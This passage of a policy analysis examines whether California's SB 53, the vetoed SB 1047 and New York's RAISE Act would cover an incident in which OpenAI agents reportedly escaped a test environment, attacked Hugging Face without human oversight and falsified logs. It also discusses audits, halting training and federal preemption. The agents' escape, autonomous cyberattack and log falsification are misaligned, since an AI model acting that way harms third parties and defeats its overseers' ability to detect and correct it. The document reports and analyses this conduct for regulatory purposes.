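It is harder to show that the incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. As Arnold and Llerena point out, most improvements in a model's abilities raise the possible harm to some degree, and this attack fell far short of killing 50 people or destroying $1 billion in property. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes models that evade their developer's control and models that carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents did both,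 and the company did not notice. The same behavior aimed at a hospital or a power grid could have killed people. OpenAI could argue that the attack revealed an existing risk rather than increasing it, but on that reading almost no incident would be reportable before a disaster.

The evidence since late August therefore favors treating the incident as reportable, though a company could still disagree in good faith. This uncertainty is a defect in the law, because a developer has to decide within days whether its model was deceptive and how dangerous that was, even though reports are meant to help the government find that out. Arnold and Llerena recommend making loss of control and model theft reportable even when nobody is hurt, along with other unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures. New York's RAISE Act defines critical safety incidents identically, so the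 same uncertainty will arise there.

The Office of Emergency Services took the opposite view. At the August 10 hearing, Jonathan Snow, deputy director of its Homeland Security Division, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He testified roughly two weeks before METR and Redwood published their findings about the falsified logs. The legislature's background paper for the hearing described the reporting duty as covering death, bodily injury and damage above $1 billion. It omitted deception, the only ground on which the incident might have been reportable.

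The office later told Mission Local that lawmakers did not intend SB 53 to make AI companies report every cybersecurity problem. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI had to report this one. Even if it did, the report would have been confidential and would have required little more than a date and a short summary.

### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047, his vetoed 2024 bill, would have covered the incident. He is probably right about reporting. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to tell the Attorney General about any "artificial intelligence safety incident", defined as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of four ways:

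1. A model acts autonomously, other than at a user's request.
2. Someone steals, misuses or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or the weights escape or are released by accident.
3. Technical or administrative controls suffer a critical failure.
4. Someone uses a model without authorization to cause or materially enable critical harm.

The attack on Hugging Face fits autonomous action that no user requested, and the escape from the test environment looks like a critical failure of technical controls. Neither category requires deception or physical injury. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the incident increased the risk of a critical harm, such as a major cyberattack on infrastructure. But SB 1047 did not require the increase to be "material", so the company would have had a weaker case for not reporting it.

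It is much less certain that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Its ban on models that posed an unreasonable risk did not apply to models a developer used only for training and testing, so OpenAI could have run the same test. The bill would also have required OpenAI to be able to shut down its models, but a shutdown helps only once someone knows there is a problem. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI argues that SB 1047 would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits and require further measures against loss of control. An auditor might have found the weakness in OpenAI's test environment, but the yearly audits would have started only in 2026, and the first might not have been finished by July.

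Governor Gavin Newsom's office answered the criticism by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But updating it requires a new law, because the legislature removed the Attorney General's power to change, by regulation, which developers it covers.

Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the eight California members of Congress who wrote to Newsom about SB 1047 in 2024, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna prefers federal regulation.

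### How far to trust developers' reports

SB 53 relies on developers to describe their own risks accurately, and the Hugging Face incident gives some reason to doubt that they will. According to the state's allegations, as reported by Xinhua, OpenAI told state investigators about more than 80 cases in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack, it probably did not require disclosure of most of the others.

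The outside investigation by METR and Redwood also had limits, which OpenAI set. The researchers could examine only 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although the company had noticed irregular behavior in May. They agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Their findings are good evidence of what the agents did but reveal much less about why OpenAI failed to stop them, which is what a regulator would most need to know.

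METR examined a developer's reasoning more closely in October, in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

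Examples that Anthropic showed METR but withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. SB 53 also lets developers redact what they publish, so even an accurate public summary can leave readers with too favorable an impression. Anthropic deserves credit for letting METR see the material and publish its criticism, which no law required.

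*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, makes the best case for starting with disclosure. Lawmakers may lock in rules that do not work if they act too early, but may leave the public exposed if they wait. Disclosure produces evidence about the risks while lawmakers decide what else to require. In the meantime, the law lets companies choose their own safety practices and lets government bodies verify their claims.

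SB 53 gives officials few ways to verify anything. It requires no audits, and the state learned about the 80 losses of control through an Attorney General's investigation that began after the Hugging Face attack. Ziosi accepts that California needs to build independent evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The state still has to settle basic questions, such as how detailed a framework must be. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the working group behind SB 53 and co-wrote the report, has since joined Anthropic. Another co-author now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

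### The lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in September. On September 30 he served OpenAI with a subpoena, which his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He wanted more information about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they posed, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

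California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation by answering subpoenas with "just a smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

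An OpenAI spokesperson said California's lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. The spokesperson also said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

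The suit is based on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on its public nuisance law. Bonta is asking for a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, although a court could count violations differently. Bonta also wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI operates and to make it surrender any profits from the alleged violations, and these remedies matter more than the penalties. The older laws may let a judge control how OpenAI tests its models, which SB 53 leaves to the company.

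### Proposals to strengthen the law

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to better secure the whole development process (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, warned that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but said the safeguards might be needed anyway. If the new duties applied only to large frontier developers, as most of SB 53's do, they would add little to a startup's costs.

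California has two other new laws on AI auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of auditors with state credentials (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, a court may consider the audit, but a good result does not guarantee that the company will win. The state must publish its criteria for these auditors by May 1, 2027. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state and meet standards of independence, starting in 2029.

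Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 on September 18, telling state agencies to put the audit laws into effect faster and to recommend policies on mandatory independent verification, auditors based inside companies, emergency shutdown and broader incident reporting. Two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill that included audits and a shutdown requirement. The recommendations were due on November 16, and the state had not released them when Moses wrote the next day.

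On December 7, legislators introduced a package of bills that would temporarily ban work on self-improving AI, set safety standards and require emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The package appears to include the Assure Act, which news outlets described the same day. Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026) reports that the act would place outside auditors inside major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and more of the development process. State officials could also halt the training of a model in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*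 reports that Bonta and a state senator are also backing "speed limits" on AI development. This may be another name for the temporary ban.

The power to halt training would be new in state law. Companies could still train models without prior approval until officials stepped in. Using the power would also depend on officials learning of an emergency in time, and in July OpenAI needed Hugging Face to tell it about its own models. Auditors inside the company might have noticed sooner.

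None of these proposals is law yet. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign any bill the legislature passes. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of legislators vote to bring it into force sooner.

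## New York's RAISE Act and the federal challenge to state laws

Nine months after Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act. Its central rule, like SB 1047's, barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, but only after lawmakers agreed to replace it with a text modeled on SB 53. The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a court or Congress stops it. President Trump has told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and some members of Congress want to override those laws.

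### The bill of June 2025

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models.

The two thresholds were close together when the bill passed. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs roughly $140 million. If better chips halved the price of an operation, the same training run would cost $70 million and fall below the bill's cost threshold. The bill also covered smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model (distillation) if the compute cost more than $5 million.

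It banned the release of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". That meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or from a crime the model committed without meaningful human intervention. The ban also covered in-house use, except for training, development and testing. Before release, a developer had to put safeguards in place, publish a safety protocol, and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The Attorney General could ask for a nearly unredacted copy of the protocol and could ask a court to stop a violation.

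Neither the June bill nor the final act requires audits. An earlier draft with the same title, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, mentioned an audit report and had a section on employees' rights, but legislators had dropped both by June. Some legal briefings wrongly report an audit requirement. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists a yearly independent audit, and JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes a duty to audit.

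State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the bill, compared its safeguards to seatbelts and airbags in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025). Carmakers may not sell cars that fail federal safety standards, so the comparison fits the June bill better than the law that came out of the governor's office.

### What Hochul changed

Hochul signed the June text on December 19, 2025, on the condition that the legislature pass amendments she had already negotiated, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. She signed those amendments, S8828, on March 27, 2026. They repealed the original article before it took effect and replaced it with a new one, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

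| | Passed in June 2025 | Signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Illegal if the risk is unreasonable | Legal unless the developer's own framework forbids it |
| Main test for a large developer | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Size of catastrophe | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured | More than 50 |
| Reportable incidents | Broad list, with no injury needed | California's four kinds |
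| State access to the full safety plan | On request | No express right |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders against violations | Available under the act | Not mentioned in the act |
| Outside audits | None | None |

In her signing memo, Hochul objected that the June bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She also wanted New York to match California. According to GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI With Transparency & Reporting Rules*, she said the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind.

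Her complaint about specificity was fair. The June bill did not state how much risk was unreasonable or which safeguards were appropriate, and a company could have faced a $10 million penalty for misjudging either. The amendments removed the standard rather than making it more specific, and left each company to write its own.

The new revenue test also changes which companies have the most duties. A startup that spends $300 million of investors' money on training but earns little would have been a large developer under the June bill. Under the final act, as under SB 53, it has only the basic duties of a smaller developer. But the final act has no minimum compute cost, so those basic duties will still apply when 10^26 operations become cheap.

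Gounardes presented the final act as a success. His New York State Senate announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, describes "key additional protections" that California's SB 53 lacks, including a dedicated office and more detailed safety plans. That comparison is accurate, but the final act dropped the only rule in his own bill that could have made releasing a dangerous model illegal.

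### Where New York goes further than California

Most of the final act repeats SB 53, including the ten topics in the framework and the contents of the transparency report. One difference is that the RAISE Act requires a large frontier developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while SB 53 requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one. The Attorney General can seek a penalty when a company fails to publish a "compliant" document, so publishing a framework that promises only "appropriate" testing could itself violate the act. This partly fixes SB 53's main weakness, which is that a company can lower its legal risk by promising less. How much it helps depends on how a court or regulator interprets "in detail".

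New York also requires developers to report critical safety incidents sooner than California does. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has, while California allows 15 days from discovery. The "reasonable belief" clause stops a company from delaying its report by drawing out an internal investigation.

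However, the act copies California's definition of a critical safety incident word for word, so companies must report the same incidents, only sooner. After another incident like the Hugging Face break-in, in which nobody was hurt, a company would again have to decide whether its model's deception made the incident reportable, with less time to do it. The June bill would have handled such a case better because it covered models acting on their own and critical failures of technical controls, as long as the incident gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

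A repeat violation can cost $3 million in New York, three times California's maximum but still a small sum for a large AI company. As in California, the Attorney General can seek these penalties only from large frontier developers. The act does not limit remedies under other laws, so she could also try to use a New York statute that lets her seek court orders against businesses that repeatedly break the law. California's Attorney General similarly sued OpenAI under older laws.

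Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protections. New York's general whistleblower statute, section 740 of the Labor Law, fills much of the gap. It protects workers who reasonably believe that their employer is breaking the law or creating a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It also covers many independent contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out.

### The new office and its powers

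The final act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York's banks and insurers. Large frontier developers must pay the office's costs in proportionate shares, so it does not have to compete for money in the state budget. In September, a little over three months before the law takes effect, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported on the office's first full-time employee.

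The office's power to make rules may turn out to be New York's most important addition. The office can write rules to carry out the act and can consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that serve safety and transparency. The act's examples include further information after a critical safety incident and the submission of frameworks to the office. DWT points out that California's Office of Emergency Services has no such broad power under SB 53.

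The office could probably use this power to define how detailed a framework must be. It might also require reports of near misses, such as a loss of control that hurt nobody, although a developer could argue that this changes the legislature's definition of an incident. The power concerns information, so the office would find it hard to use it to ban the release of dangerous models. Hochul has said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", according to Spangler, but that would probably need new legislation too.

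Incident reports are confidential, as in California, but the office may pass them to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes sharing them with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This would help states without their own frontier AI law. The office's first annual public summary of incidents is not due until January 2028, a year after California's.

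Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act on November 17. The unit will also handle other laws, including rules on chatbots and suicidal users, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

### The disclosure statement

No large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in any part of New York State without a current disclosure statement on file and its share of the office's costs paid. The statement must give:

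- every name under which the company does business
- the addresses of its headquarters and its New York offices
- its major owners, meaning anyone with at least 5 percent of a private company, now or in the past five years, or at least 50 percent of a public one
- three people whom officials can contact.

The company must renew the statement every two years, and sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially.

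A company must have a statement on file before it may operate, but this is not pre-approval. The statement contains nothing about what a model can do or how the company tested it, and the act gives officials no power to reject the statement because a model is dangerous.

After a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information. A full year of fines would total $365,000, which would not deter a large AI company by itself, but the Attorney General might also seek the act's larger penalties for a missing document.

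One clear benefit of the statement is that the office must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed, while SB 53 has no such list. Anyone will be able to check the list and then look for each company's framework and transparency reports.

The Department of Financial Services said the office, now named the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, opened its registration portal on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large frontier developers must register by January 1.

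An Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), so developers will have a third state's rules to follow.

### What an executive order can do to a state law

Trump signed his order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones". In it, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous and to withhold some broadband grants from states that had them. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

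The order does not stop states from enforcing their AI laws, although StateScoop describes it as "banning states from enforcing their laws regulating artificial intelligence". A president could not impose such a ban alone. Under the Constitution, federal law overrides state law, but an executive order counts as federal law for this purpose only when it rests on a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president. No statute lets the president cancel state AI laws. An agency's regulation can override state law if Congress gave the agency authority over the subject, but it is doubtful that the FCC, which was created to regulate communications, has authority over how companies train and test AI models.

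The government can still sue. DWT outlines two constitutional arguments it might use against the RAISE Act, and both would apply to SB 53.

One legal argument against the RAISE Act concerns interstate commerce. Because the Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, courts strike down state laws that discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade far more than they benefit the state. A developer cannot easily run one safety program for New York and another for Texas, so New York's rules affect how it works everywhere. But the act treats New York companies the same as others. The argument is also hard to win because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law restricting sales of pork from closely confined pigs, even though most of the farmers it affected were in other states.

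The other argument is that the laws violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. Courts generally let a state require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products, such as test results, but are more skeptical when a state makes a company explain its views on a disputed subject. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation. A developer could argue that its opinion about when a model becomes catastrophically dangerous is just as contested. The states could answer that they do not tell companies what to conclude, and that a safety plan describes a company's own conduct. The First Amendment argument is the more serious threat to the two laws, though probably more to the safety frameworks they require than to the incident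 reports.

In April 2026, DWT said the two laws could be "prime targets" for a federal challenge. JD Supra advises companies to assume that both states' requirements are still fully in effect, because the order changes nothing until an agency or court acts. California has continued to enforce its laws, and New York has gone ahead with its portal.

### Preemption in Congress

Congress could override the state laws with an ordinary statute. In May 2025 the House passed, as part of a large budget bill, a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 that July. The ban included no federal rules to replace the state ones, which helped unite Republican and Democratic state officials against it.

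In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would preempt state laws for three years. In exchange, it would provide for audits and, according to StateScoop, authorize $100 million a year for the federal center that tests AI models. That is ten times the center's current budget. A coalition of state lawmakers wrote to Congress that month to oppose the draft.

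As of mid-November, the proposal was still a discussion draft with no effect on state law. It was open for comment, and the plan was to then formally introduce it and split it into separate bills for different committees.

The argument for a single national rule is strongest for frontier models. A company releases the same model in every state, so a legislature in Albany or Sacramento effectively makes rules for people who cannot vote it out. The company may also have to report one incident to several state offices, with different deadlines and forms. Federal agencies have classified intelligence and experts on nuclear and biological weapons, which state emergency and banking regulators lack.

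Supporters of state laws reply that there is still no national rule. The state laws also conflict less than the word "patchwork" suggests. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* found that the amendments may make it easier to comply in several states. In the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, Danny Tobey, a partner at the law firm DLA Piper, said the two laws may become "a de facto federal standard". A company that meets New York's 72-hour deadline will normally have met California's too. New York's office can also accept reports made under an equivalent or stricter federal rule, as long as it gets a copy, so Congress could end much of the duplication by passing such a rule, without overriding state laws.

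The case for a national rule is therefore good, but it does not justify preemption before that rule exists. The Obernolte-Trahan draft at least includes audits. The public could end up with better information than it gets now if those audits were mandatory and started on the day the state laws lapsed. But if they started two years into a three-year preemption, developers would have neither state disclosure duties nor federal audits for most of that time. A broadly worded preemption clause could also block suits under general laws, such as California's suit against OpenAI, as well as laws written for AI.

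### Amodei's proposal and Sacks's objection

Some of the strongest proposals for federal regulation now come from the AI industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed legislation for frontier developers. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

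Amodei's proposal goes well beyond the state laws because it would let officials stop work on a model before the model exists. SB 53 and the RAISE Act let a company train any model it wants and report on it later. The proposal is also a large change for Anthropic, which in 2025 preferred disclosure to stricter rules.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that a leading company was asking for rules that would protect its own position. Opponents of licensing made the same objection to Sam Altman in 2023. It has some merit, because Anthropic can house evaluators and wait 90 days more easily than a smaller rival can, and its staff would know more about the rules than almost anyone applying them.

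But the objection is about who gains from the rules, and a rule that helps Anthropic can still prevent a disaster. Congress could reduce that advantage by applying the rules only to the most capable models and having the government, not the developers, choose and pay the evaluators. It would also need to publish the standard for blocking a training run. Even if a new statute left out the power to block training runs, officials could still use a similar power, as the export-control directive to Anthropic in June 2026 showed.
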